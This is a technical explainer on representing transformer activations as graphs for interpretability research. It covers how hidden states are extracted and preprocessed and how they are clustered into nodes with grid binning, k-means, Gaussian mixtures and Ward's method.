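# Graph representations of transformer activations for interpretability

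## What is a graph of activations?

A graph of activations is a map of the internal states of a neural network, usually a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. A transformer turns each piece of a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises that vector at every layer. Researchers collect many of these vectors, group similar ones, and treat each group as a point on the map. They join two points when the groups share members, or when one group tends to follow the other as the model processes text. This work belongs to interpretability, the study of how a model gets from its input to its output. Papers use many names for these maps, and "activation graph" covers them all.

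### One sentence inside a model

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. The split differs from model to model. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026) that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta.

Consider the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, followed through Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. The model begins by looking up a stored vector for each token, its embedding, which has 2,560 numbers. Then come 34 layers, and each layer changes the vector in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other tokens. It consists of several units called heads, which work in parallel. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer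 on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, each head computes a weighted sum over the vectors of the current token and the tokens before it, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. A feed-forward block, also called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the vector that was there before. For token i and layer l, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as

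h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the feed-forward block. The vector h(i, l) is the hidden state: what the transformer holds for one token after one layer. "Activation vector" is another name for the same thing.

At any layer, a token's vector is the sum of its embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer can cancel earlier information by adding its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and points out that it has no preferred coordinates. Rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged, so the architecture fixes no meaning for any single number in a hidden state. Rotation also preserves distances between whole vectors, so these distances are a safer basis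 for grouping than individual coordinates.

After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For the Dallas prompt, Gemma gives "Austin" 92%. Zahedi and colleagues applied a similar conversion at earlier layers and found that a hidden state, which starts as the vector for its own token, can come to represent a different word. At the token "Dallas", *Texas* ranked high from layer 6, but *Dallas* ranked first until *Texas* replaced it at layer 28. At the final token, "is", the top word was *Texas* at layer 25 and then the answer, *Austin*.

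A hidden state therefore describes a token in its context, and the same word can have very different hidden states in different sentences. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) shows several clusters for the word "trump", each with a different facet of its meaning. Even a short prompt produces many vectors. If each word in the Dallas prompt is one token, and so is the colon, the prompt has ten tokens, and the 34 layers produce 340 hidden states, or 870,400 numbers.

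### Nodes, edges and four choices

In mathematics, a graph is a set of nodes, also called vertices, and a set of edges that each join two nodes. For example, *Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) groups the steps that a reasoning model wrote while solving mathematical word problems, and treats each group as a node. One group contains multiplications, another contains additions, and a third contains sentences that begin with "Wait", where the model rechecks its work.

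Suppose a solution multiplies, adds, rechecks and then multiplies again. The edge from multiplication to addition has a direction because the addition came second. An edge can also have a weight, a number that expresses how strong or frequent the connection is. In *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), the weight is an estimated probability, so if 30 out of 40 multiplications lead straight to an addition, the edge from multiplication to addition has weight 0.75. A path is a route through the graph along its edges. The path in this example is a cycle because it ends where it began. An edge has no direction when the relation between its two nodes is symmetrical, as when two groups have members in common.

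To build an activation graph, researchers choose which vectors to collect, how to group them, how to connect the groups, and what to measure on the finished graph. Minegishi and colleagues collected hidden states from a single layer, by default about nine-tenths of the way up the model, and averaged them over each line of written reasoning, so that one vector stood for one step. They grouped the vectors from all the questions using k-means, an algorithm that divides points among a preset number of clusters, here 200, by assigning each point to the nearest cluster mean, or centroid. Each centroid became a node. For each question, they then drew a directed edge from each step's node to the next step's node, so each solution has its own edges over a shared set of nodes. Finally, they set each edge's length to the straight-line distance between its two centroids and measured properties such as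 the number of cycles and the diameter, which is the longest of the shortest paths between connected nodes.

The transformer does not determine any of these choices. Using the hidden state of the last token in each line, a middle layer, or 50 clusters would produce a different graph from the same run of the same model. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) objects that k-means centroids have no dynamical meaning of their own and that the graph changes with the layer, the way the text is cut into steps, the clustering algorithm and the stage of training. Such graphs can still serve as descriptions, but a difference between two models' graphs means little unless the researchers made the same choices for both, and a property found under one set of choices needs checking under others.

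The literature contains three main kinds of activation graph. To build a Mapper graph, researchers divide the data into overlapping slices, cluster the points within each slice, and join the clusters that share points. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to vectors for offensive and inoffensive tweets. A transition graph has directed edges that record which node follows which as the model processes or writes text. Concept clusters are groups of words that the model represents in similar ways, and they become a graph or a tree once someone adds relations between them.

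Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) demonstrate that last step in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*. BERT is an older language model in which each token draws on the words on both sides of it. They took about 210,000 word occurrences from news text and, for each layer, sorted the hidden states into 1,000 clusters. Their hierarchical method starts with single vectors and repeatedly merges the most similar groups. Two clusters that merge into the same larger group are siblings, and human annotators judged whether sibling clusters also made sense as one. For instance, a cluster of American rock bands and a cluster of British rock bands combine into a node for rock bands in general. The edges of such a tree represent inclusion, not the order in which words or ideas occur.

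### The model's own graph

A transformer also has a computational graph, which represents the calculations the model performs and is defined without clustering. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) treats individual token states as nodes and the operations that carry information between them as edges. By its count, a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges for an input of 100 tokens. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) adopts a coarser definition, in which the nodes are whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge means that one component's output is an input to another. Attribution graphs, whose nodes are learned features, also trace contributions within a single prompt.

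Transition graphs are easy to confuse with computational graphs because both may have hidden states in their nodes. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023), a survey of the field, separates the study of a network's structure, with neurons as vertices, from the study of the activations the network produces. A computational graph cannot contain cycles, since each operation uses only the results of earlier operations. But the sequence of steps in a transition graph can loop many times, since a model may return to an earlier kind of step, such as writing a second multiplication ten lines after the first.

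An edge in a computational graph represents an operation that the model carries out, even if that operation matters little for the answer. An edge in an activation graph usually represents a statistical relation such as overlap, similarity or succession, which alone is not enough to establish whether one node influenced another. For example, if rechecking often follows multiplication, the multiplications may cause the rechecks, or difficult questions may cause both. The first explanation is possible because the model's earlier steps are part of its input when it writes the next one.

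To test whether an activation affects the output, researchers intervene by changing it during a run. Meng and colleagues did this with prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right continuation is "Seattle". They ran GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, normally, then with random noise in the embeddings of the subject, and then with the same noise but with one hidden state reset to its value from the normal run. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Resetting a single hidden state, at layer 15 of the subject's last token, restored 8.7 of those points. This is evidence that the state has a causal role, which clustering alone could not provide.

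Information can be readable in a hidden state without contributing to the model's answer. In the Dallas prompt, Zahedi and colleagues replaced the *Texas* component with *California* at the token "Dallas" in layer 21, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, with a probability of 89%. In a larger set of such questions, swaps at the city token redirected the answer 92 to 98% of the time. The name of the state or country was also readable at the final token, but edits there showed that the model was not using it. Lincroft and colleagues distinguish observational methods, which read internal states without altering them, from interventional methods, which alter a state and measure the effect. Building an activation graph is an observational method, even if a researcher adds experiments afterwards.

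### Why researchers want a summary

The main reason is that there are too many vectors for anyone to look through one at a time. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) ran LLaMA-7B on 64 passages of 2,048 tokens each and recorded a vector for each token at six points in each of the model's 32 layers. This produced about 25 million vectors from text no longer than a book or so.

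*VISIT* (2023) points out that a full drawing of the computational graph would be unreadable, because each layer has thousands of neurons. One remedy is to prune it. The *LM Transparency Tool* (2024) displays only the part that matters for a given prediction, and Kervadec and colleagues found that roughly a thousandth of the edges is enough to recover a model's most likely next token. In their example of a 100-token input, that is still about 5,000 edges, and the pruned graph describes only that input.

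An activation graph groups activations from many inputs into few enough nodes for a person to inspect. Minegishi and colleagues use 200 nodes, and Dalvi and colleagues use 1,000 clusters per layer. A researcher can read the words or sentences in a node and try to name it. The graph also allows comparisons that would be impractical vector by vector. *TopoAlign* (2026) lists studies that use Mapper graphs to track how a model's representations change across layers or during fine-tuning for a particular task.

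Clustering also appeals to researchers because it needs no predefined list of categories, so it can find groupings that nobody thought to look for. Much earlier work started from a list, such as nouns and verbs, and tested whether a model's vectors encoded those categories. Dalvi and colleagues object that this gives a narrow view of what a model has learned and builds in the bias of whoever wrote the list. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) still give much the same motive in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*. They say that hidden states hold rich information about meaning, but that it remains difficult to tell what that information is.

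A graph loses the differences between hidden states in the same node, including differences that may matter to the model's answer. For example, if a graph has one node for multiplication, a correct product and a wrong one can easily end up in that node.

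## How are hidden states extracted and prepared?

Before grouping vectors, researchers have to decide which text to run through the model, which vectors to keep, and whether to average or rescale them. These decisions affect which vectors lie close together and therefore which share a node.

### From text to stored vectors

The first step is to choose a corpus. Ning and colleagues took passages from PG-19, a collection of books written before 1919, so a graph of their vectors could not have a node for program code. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compares how models represent ten languages. It uses the same 1,012 sentences in each language so that differences in subject matter are not mistaken for differences in language.

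Next, researchers run the model with its weights fixed and copy the vectors it computes. They can copy from several places in each layer. Ning and colleagues used six: the output of the normalization step before attention, the output of attention, the running sum after the attention output is added, and the same three places around the feed-forward block. Only the last of these, the running sum after the feed-forward output is added, is the hidden state h(i, l). The choice matters because attention outputs and feed-forward outputs occupied separate regions of the space in the middle layers of both GPT-2 and LLaMA. A graph that mixed them would probably group vectors by the component that produced them rather than by the content of the text.

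Each vector then needs a label recording its token, the surrounding text, its position and its layer. Readers can't interpret a list of 4,096 numbers directly, so they need these labels to name a node. The labels also let readers check whether a node's members share a topic or only a position in the text.

Storage is often the tightest limit. For a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, each token yields

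32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.

At two bytes per number, that is about 262 kilobytes per token, so a million tokens need about 262 gigabytes. A single layer needs about 8 gigabytes, which is one reason many studies use only one layer.

At two bytes per number, Ning and colleagues' 25 million LLaMA vectors would fill about 206 gigabytes. They compressed each vector from 4,096 numbers to 512 before plotting, but measured lengths on the full vectors. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran about 19.5 million tokens through each model and kept only running statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, instead of the vectors. Those statistics are enough to survey extreme values, but building a graph requires the individual vectors.

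### Tools for capturing activations

The most direct way to extract hidden states is with Hugging Face's Transformers library. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the setting `output_hidden_states=True` returns the embeddings plus one array per layer, so a model with 32 layers gives 33 arrays. The first array holds the embeddings and is easy to mistake for the output of layer 1. According to the same page, the last array may differ from `last_hidden_state` because some models normalize the final vectors before returning them. Two people who both collect "the last layer" can therefore get vectors on different scales.

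TransformerLens is an interpretability library that names every capture point in a model. A single command, `run_with_cache`, returns the model's predictions together with all the named activations (TransformerLens, *The Hook System*). A filter can restrict the capture to, for example, the hidden state after each layer, which saves memory. Earlier versions reimplemented every supported model separately. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes a new design that wraps Hugging Face's own code and covers 48 architectures and 9,000 models.

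The new version also no longer adjusts a model's weights by default when loading them. The old adjustments, which included centering the weights that write into the residual stream, didn't change the model's predictions but could change its hidden states. So a graph made with an older version may not match a graph of the same model made with the new one.

NNsight works with any model written in PyTorch, the usual programming framework for neural networks. The user writes ordinary code inside a block called a trace and marks the values to save. A trace can stop once it reaches the layer of interest, which is often two to five times faster than a full run, according to the NNsight documentation. The same code can also run remotely on the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues built (*NNsight and NDIF*, 2025) for researchers who want to study models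 too large for their own computers.

NeuroX comes closest to a ready-made pipeline for concept clusters. It reads a file with one sentence per line, runs the model on the whole corpus and writes the vectors to disk. It also combines the vectors for the fragments of a split word into one, and leaves out special tokens unless the user asks for them. Another option randomizes the model's weights to provide an untrained model for comparison. By default, NeuroX stores four bytes per number, which doubles the storage totals above.

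For one layer of a small model, any of these tools will do. NeuroX takes the least code if the unit is a word. TransformerLens and NNsight are better suited to projects that later test a graph, since they can also change activations during a run.

Speed matters with large models or long outputs. *vLLM-Lens* presents a plug-in for vLLM, a program for running language models quickly. Its developers generated 1,000 responses with OPT-30B, an open model from Meta, and saved one layer's hidden states for every token. The plug-in was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face's library, 10.6 times faster than NNsight's own vLLM version and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. However, they had tuned it on the same computing cluster they used for the test, and a newer NNsight matched it on a single processor in a provisional trial. The plug-in handles only the residual stream, which is all an activation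 graph needs.

### Tokens, words and averages

One vector can represent a token, a word, a prompt or a step of reasoning. Keeping a vector for every token preserves the most detail, but common words and punctuation then make up much of the data.

Another option is to keep only the hidden state of each prompt's last token, as *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) does to compare prompts. In a GPT-style model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole prompt. The model also predicts the next token from this hidden state, which may therefore reflect that prediction more than the prompt's content. In the Dallas example, the last token's hidden state ended up representing *Austin*, a word that is not in the prompt.

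The third option is to average. For a span of T tokens, the mean is

m = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

where each h is one token's hidden state at the chosen layer. *LinguaMap* (2026) averages over whole prompts to compare English with other languages, since a prompt and its translation can split into very different numbers of tokens. Within a single word, NeuroX can use the average, the first fragment or, by default, the last. The last is a sensible default for GPT-style models because only that fragment's vector can reflect the complete word. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, used NeuroX to merge fragments so that they could show each concept as a cloud of whole words.

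Averaging token vectors discards their order and how far apart they were. The mean can also fall in a region where no single token's vector ever lies. Averaging also shrinks local differences. If two 30-token lines of reasoning differ in one digit and the vectors of the other 29 tokens are identical, the distance between the two means is one-thirtieth of the distance between the two digits' vectors. In practice, attention can carry the difference into the vectors of later tokens, so the means may be somewhat farther apart.

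### Centering, scaling and principal components

There are two common ways to say how close two vectors x and y are. Euclidean distance, ‖x − y‖, is the length of the straight line between them. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.

Centering subtracts the dataset's mean vector, μ, from every vector. Euclidean distances stay the same because every point shifts by the same vector, but cosine similarities can change substantially. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Their mean is (10, 0), so centering turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. The Euclidean distance between them is 2 both before and after centering.

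Scaling to unit length divides each vector by its own length, so that x becomes x / ‖x‖. This removes all differences of length. For two scaled vectors u and v,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity now rank pairs in the same way. The order of the two operations matters. In the example, scaling without centering leaves the two vectors only 0.2 apart, while centering first and then scaling leaves them 2 apart, the greatest distance possible between unit vectors. Garg and colleagues compared ordinary k-means with a version that clusters unit-length vectors. In the second version they then multiplied each centroid by the average length of its members, to put back some of the information that scaling had removed.

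Modern transformers perform a similar operation, normalizing each vector before it enters an attention or feed-forward block, as Ferrando and colleagues describe. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. (That average is a single number for each vector, unlike μ, which is a vector for the whole dataset.) Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Either way, the next block receives almost no information about a vector's length, which is a good reason to ignore length when grouping vectors. Length still has some effect on the model, because an update of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one.

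Principal component analysis, or PCA, reduces the number of coordinates. It finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

C = (1/N) Σ (x − μ)(x − μ)ᵀ

where N is the number of vectors. Keeping the first k of them as the columns of a matrix V gives each vector k new coordinates:

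z = Vᵀ(x − μ)

PCA with every component kept only rotates the data, so distances between points don't change. Keeping fewer components can shrink distances but never increase them, and vectors that differ only in the discarded directions become the same point. Ning and colleagues skipped centering to keep the origin in place. Without centering, the first component points mostly toward the mean if the data lie far from the origin.

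PCA ranks directions by how much the data vary along them, so keeping only the top components can discard important information. Holmström and colleagues tested a measure of how far a model mixes its languages, which first applies PCA and keeps enough components for 98% of the variance. In Qwen3-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, two components were enough at the layer with the highest score. The researchers then trained simple classifiers to tell which of ten languages a vector came from. In the layers with high scores, the classifiers did no better than chance on the components PCA had kept, but were 96 to 99% accurate on those it had discarded. The high scores therefore indicated thorough mixing even though the languages were easy to tell apart in the full vectors. An activation graph built after the same PCA step would be misleading in the same way. Keeping a fixed and generous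 number of components, such as 512, is safer than keeping a fixed share of the variance.

### Narrow cones and dominant dimensions

Hidden states often crowd into a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, a property called anisotropy. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures it in two ways. One is the average cosine similarity of randomly paired vectors. The other is the mean-norm ratio, the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors:

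MNR = ‖(1/M) Σ h‖ / ((1/M) Σ ‖h‖)

where M is the number of vectors. Both measures are near 0 when vectors spread evenly and near 1 when they share a dominant direction. For a large set of unit-length vectors, the average cosine is roughly the square of the ratio.

Recent measurements of average cosine similarity differ widely. Holmström and colleagues studied 21 models and found averages from 0.86 in the smallest BLOOM model to 0.99 in several others, at the layers where languages mix most. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* reports about 0.2 for a Llama and a Mistral model but about 0.8 for Pythia, with little change from layer to layer. It compares the last tokens of different prompts and notes that tokens from the same prompt are more similar because they share context. A cosine of 0.8 can therefore be ordinary in one dataset and indicate close similarity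 in another.

The usual correction is to subtract the mean, since part of the crowding comes from a shift that all the vectors share. How much this helps depends on the method. A rule that joins any two vectors with a cosine above 0.8 would join almost everything in a model where random pairs average 0.99. A rule based on each vector's nearest neighbors uses only the ranking of similarities, which a common shift may barely disturb. Holmström and colleagues found that centering changed one neighbor-based score by only 0.003 on average. They also cite earlier work in which anisotropy had little effect on text clustering. They recommend reporting the average cosine between random pairs and the number of components that hold 98% of the variance, so that readers can judge the geometry.

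In trained models, a few coordinates often have far larger values than the rest, which can distort distances more severely. If two vectors of 4,096 numbers differ by 1,000 in one coordinate and by 1 in each of the others, that one coordinate accounts for 99.6% of the squared distance between them.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) connects such coordinates to PCA results. In models with very large activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the maximum is around 8,000, one or two components explain 50 to 90% of the variance in the affected layers. In Llama-3-8B, whose largest values are only 30 to 40, explaining that much variance takes hundreds of components. One remedy is to remove the top few components and keep the rest, whereas the usual practice is to keep the top ones. Holmström and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's vectors spread out much more evenly without the top two. The removed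 components may carry meaning, so it is worth building the graph both with and without them.

### The first token

The largest values are called massive activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as a handful of coordinates, at a single token position, with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size and almost the same for every input. Under the standard test, a coordinate must exceed 100 and be more than 1,000 times the median size of the coordinates in the same vector. Chen and colleagues applied this test to 24 recent open models and found massive activations in 20. The largest value in each model ranged from 122 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B.

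A model that fails the test can still distort distances. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, had a peak of 7,968 but failed because its typical coordinates at that token were also large, at 13.9. Model family matters more than size, so a researcher cannot assume that a new model behaves like an older one with the same number of parameters.

In many models the affected position is the first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the effect to one layer, where the feed-forward block makes the first token's vector hundreds or even thousands of times as large as the others. When Ning and colleagues fed LLaMA each token in its vocabulary as the first token, the great majority produced unusually long vectors. The special marker that normally opens LLaMA's input is therefore not the only cause, and deleting special tokens will not always solve the problem.

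These vectors can dominate an average. Suppose the first vector in a 50-token prompt is 500 times as long as each of the others. It contributes 500 units to the sum and the other 49 contribute at most 49, so the averages of very different prompts would be almost the same. Ning and colleagues usually dropped the first position from their plots. Scaling each vector to unit length before averaging also works, although the first tokens may still form their own group because they point in an unusual direction. Either correction should be made only to the copied data. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* notes that massive activations influence where the model directs its attention, and that removing them from a running model can make it worse.

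### Position and depth

Position also affects the hidden states of tokens further into the text. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and Ning and colleagues still saw the resulting spiral in its middle layers after averaging over 128 passages. LLaMA encodes position inside its attention heads instead, and its early positions formed a long tail leading into a dense cloud of later ones. This pattern could come from the encoding itself or from attention outputs becoming more alike as the context grows, and the plots don't show which. In a transition graph, such a drift could look like movement between ideas when the text has only become longer. Comparing nodes with the stored positions is a simple way to check for this.

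Vectors also tend to get longer from layer to layer. If a layer adds an update f to a hidden state x, the new squared length is

‖x + f‖² = ‖x‖² + 2 x · f + ‖f‖²

Adding an update to a hidden state makes the vector longer unless the update points far enough against it. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes this argument for residual networks in general. In the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analyzed, length grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several newer designs that limit this growth, including one that shrinks the input to each block by a factor that depends on the block's depth.

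Growth in vector length matters most when a graph combines several layers. Two vectors that point in the same direction but have lengths of 1 and 4.4 are 3.4 apart, while two vectors of length 1 at right angles, which have nothing in common, are only 1.4 apart. Euclidean clustering would therefore tend to separate early layers from late ones before it separated topics. When Ning and colleagues plotted all layers together, they scaled the vectors to unit length because the later layers otherwise dominated the plot.

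The problem is much smaller within a single layer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and found that hidden states in the same layer vary little in length and differ mainly in direction. Scaling them to unit length should therefore change few groups in a single-layer graph once the first token is removed.

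## How are hidden states grouped into nodes?

Different grouping methods can produce different nodes from the same hidden states. Suppose each hidden state had only one coordinate, and the values were 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.8 and 1.9. Bins of width 1, starting at 0, give the groups {0.1, 0.2, 0.9} and {1.1, 1.8, 1.9}. This separates 0.9 from 1.1, even though 0.9 is much closer to 1.1 than to 0.2. With k-means set to three clusters, the best result is {0.1, 0.2}, {0.9, 1.1} and {1.8, 1.9}. Unlike the fixed boundaries of bins, k-means boundaries depend on where the values lie.

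### Grids

Grid binning extends this idea to more dimensions. Researchers choose K axes, divide the range of each into M equal intervals, and note which interval each vector falls into on every axis. Vectors with the same combination of intervals share a cell, and each occupied cell becomes a node. The cells are boxes of equal size, whatever the shape of the data. Binning is fast because it doesn't compare vectors with each other, and it has no random starting point, so the same data and settings always give the same cells.

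The main difficulty is the number of possible cells, which is M^K for M intervals on each of K axes. Ten intervals on 3 axes give 10³ = 1,000 cells, but five intervals on 10 axes give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. For full vectors of 4,096 numbers, cutting each axis in half would give 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells, a number with 1,234 digits. Almost every vector would then be alone in its cell, and the graph would have about as many nodes as vectors.

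Researchers therefore reduce the number of dimensions first, usually with PCA. *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a framework for building transition graphs from language models, kept 3, 5 or 10 principal components and divided each into 5, 10 or 15 intervals, producing grids of 125 to about 577 billion cells. Even a grid of 9.8 million cells is too fine for most collections, since 200,000 vectors could occupy at most about 2% of it. But PCA loses an especially large amount of information when only three to ten components are kept.

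Equal intervals also work poorly for uneven data, because a single extreme vector can stretch an axis so far that nearly all the others land in one interval. Song and colleagues found that grids were generally worse than clustering at condensing the data into few states, and that new text more often led to previously empty cells. Intervals with equal numbers of vectors would reduce the effect of extreme vectors but still separate neighbors at the boundaries. Mapper graphs use overlapping bins to reduce this separation.

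### k-means

The aim of k-means is to place a preset number of centroids, k, as close as possible to the data. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, gives the quantity to minimize, the sum of squared errors:

SSE = Σ min ‖x − c‖²

The sum runs over all vectors x, and the minimum is over the centroids c. The standard algorithm starts with k provisional centroids, then repeatedly assigns each vector to its nearest centroid and moves each centroid to the mean of its assigned vectors. Neither step can increase the SSE, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the vectors, so the process eventually stops.

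Suppose the starting centroids for the six values are 0.1, 0.2 and 1.9. On the first pass, 0.9 joins 0.2, and 1.1 joins 1.8 and 1.9, which moves the centroids to 0.1, 0.55 and 1.6. On the second pass, 0.2 joins 0.1, and the centroids become 0.15, 0.9 and 1.6. On the third pass, 1.1 joins 0.9. The clusters are now the three close pairs, and another pass changes nothing. The final SSE is 0.03.

k-means can fail from a different start. With centroids at 0.1, 0.2 and 1.1, it stops at once with the clusters {0.1}, {0.2} and {0.9, 1.1, 1.8, 1.9}, because every point is already assigned to its nearest centroid. The SSE is about 0.75, or 25 times the best value. People usually run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest SSE. This still doesn't guarantee the best solution, since finding it is NP-hard in general, meaning no known algorithm can do it quickly for every dataset.

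The boundary between two k-means clusters is always flat and lies halfway between their centroids. K-means suits nearly spherical clusters of similar size (*To Word Senses and Beyond*, 2024). It may cut a long, thin cluster into pieces. It can also assign vectors at the edge of a large, diffuse cluster to a small, tight one beside it, because the small cluster's centroid is nearer.

The main advantage of k-means is its speed. Each pass compares every vector with k centroids, so 200,000 vectors and 1,000 clusters require 200 million distances. Comparing every pair of vectors would require about 20 billion. The speed makes it practical to cluster full vectors, or hundreds of their principal components, instead of the few components a grid can handle.

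### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture describes the data as a sum of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud has a center μ, a covariance matrix C that sets its width and orientation, and a weight π for its share of the data. The density at a vector x is

p(x) = Σ πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ)

where N is the Gaussian density. The researcher chooses the number of clouds and how flexible their shapes can be, and the fitting procedure then looks for the parameters that make the observed vectors most probable. Unlike k-means, a mixture can represent stretched and tilted clusters of different widths. A curved cluster still needs several Gaussians.

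The standard fitting method, expectation-maximization, resembles k-means. It first calculates how likely each vector is to belong to each cloud, then updates each cloud using those probabilities as weights. The probability that x belongs to cloud j is its responsibility:

Rⱼ(x) = πⱼ N(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ) / Σ πᵢ N(x | μᵢ, Cᵢ)

This is soft membership, since a vector can belong partly to several groups, whereas k-means uses hard membership and assigns each vector to exactly one. In the six-number example, three Gaussians could be centered on the pairs, at 0.15, 1.0 and 1.85, with equal weights and standard deviations of 0.3. A new value of 0.6 would then belong 56% to the middle group and 44% to the lowest. k-means would put it entirely in the middle group, although it is almost as close to the lowest.

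With thousands of dimensions, soft membership often becomes nearly hard. If one Gaussian gives a vector a log-probability that is higher by 0.01 per coordinate, the difference over 4,096 coordinates is about 41, which makes that Gaussian more than 10¹⁷ times as probable. A responsibility of 100% may therefore reflect the number of dimensions more than a clear separation between groups.

The covariance matrices are also expensive. A full one for 4,096 dimensions has 8,390,656 distinct numbers, so 1,000 Gaussians would need more than 8 billion. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, avoid this with a mixture of factor analyzers, which writes each covariance as

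Cⱼ = Wⱼ Wⱼᵀ + Ψ

The matrix Wⱼ contains ten directions in which the cloud can stretch, and Ψ allows a little independent noise in each coordinate. Storing the ten directions takes only 40,960 numbers per cloud. Shafran and colleagues used k-means to set the initial centers, then fitted mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 Gaussians to 100 million hidden states from each chosen layer of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

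Some of these Gaussians were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others covered a broad theme, such as film genres. Using more Gaussians increased the share of narrow ones. The increase was substantial in Gemma, but most of Llama's Gaussians were still broad even with 32,000. Graphs of two models can therefore have the same number of nodes but differ in whether those nodes mostly represent words or topics.

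Gaussian mixtures allow more flexible group shapes than k-means, but Song and colleagues found that small changes to a hidden state altered its group more often with a mixture. *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on Alpaca-13B by how well the resulting states helped detect false answers. The methods performed about equally below 150 groups, and the mixture did notably better above 150. This result covers one model and one detection task, so it does not establish that mixtures give better nodes in general.

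### Ward's method

Agglomerative clustering is the general name for the repeated merging, starting from single vectors, that Dalvi and colleagues applied to BERT. It stops when K clusters remain, as *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) describes. Ward's criterion selects the pair whose merger adds least to the SSE. For clusters A and B, with sizes |A| and |B| and means a and b, that increase is

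|A| |B| / (|A| + |B|) × ‖a − b‖²

In the six-number example, merging 0.1 with 0.2 raises the within-cluster sum of squares by 0.005, as does merging 1.8 with 1.9. Merging 0.9 with 1.1 raises it by 0.02. The next merger, between two neighboring pairs, would raise it by about 0.72, which is 36 times as much and a good reason to stop at three clusters.

The formula also penalizes mergers of large clusters. Merging two clusters of 1,000 vectors increases the within-cluster sum of squares 1,000 times as much as merging two single vectors the same distance apart. Ward's method therefore favors compact clusters of similar size, much like k-means, which has the same objective. Whether agglomerative clustering makes assumptions about shape depends on the merging rule, although *To Word Senses and Beyond* describes it as free of them. Single linkage, which merges the clusters with the closest pair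 of members, can recover a long, curved group, but a few stray vectors can also make it join two separate groups.

Ward's method has no random start, and one run produces a clustering for every number of clusters from N down to 1. Researchers can set the number of clusters, K, or stop merging at a chosen distance, so that the number depends on the data. However, the algorithm never undoes a merger, so an early mistake remains in every later level of the tree.

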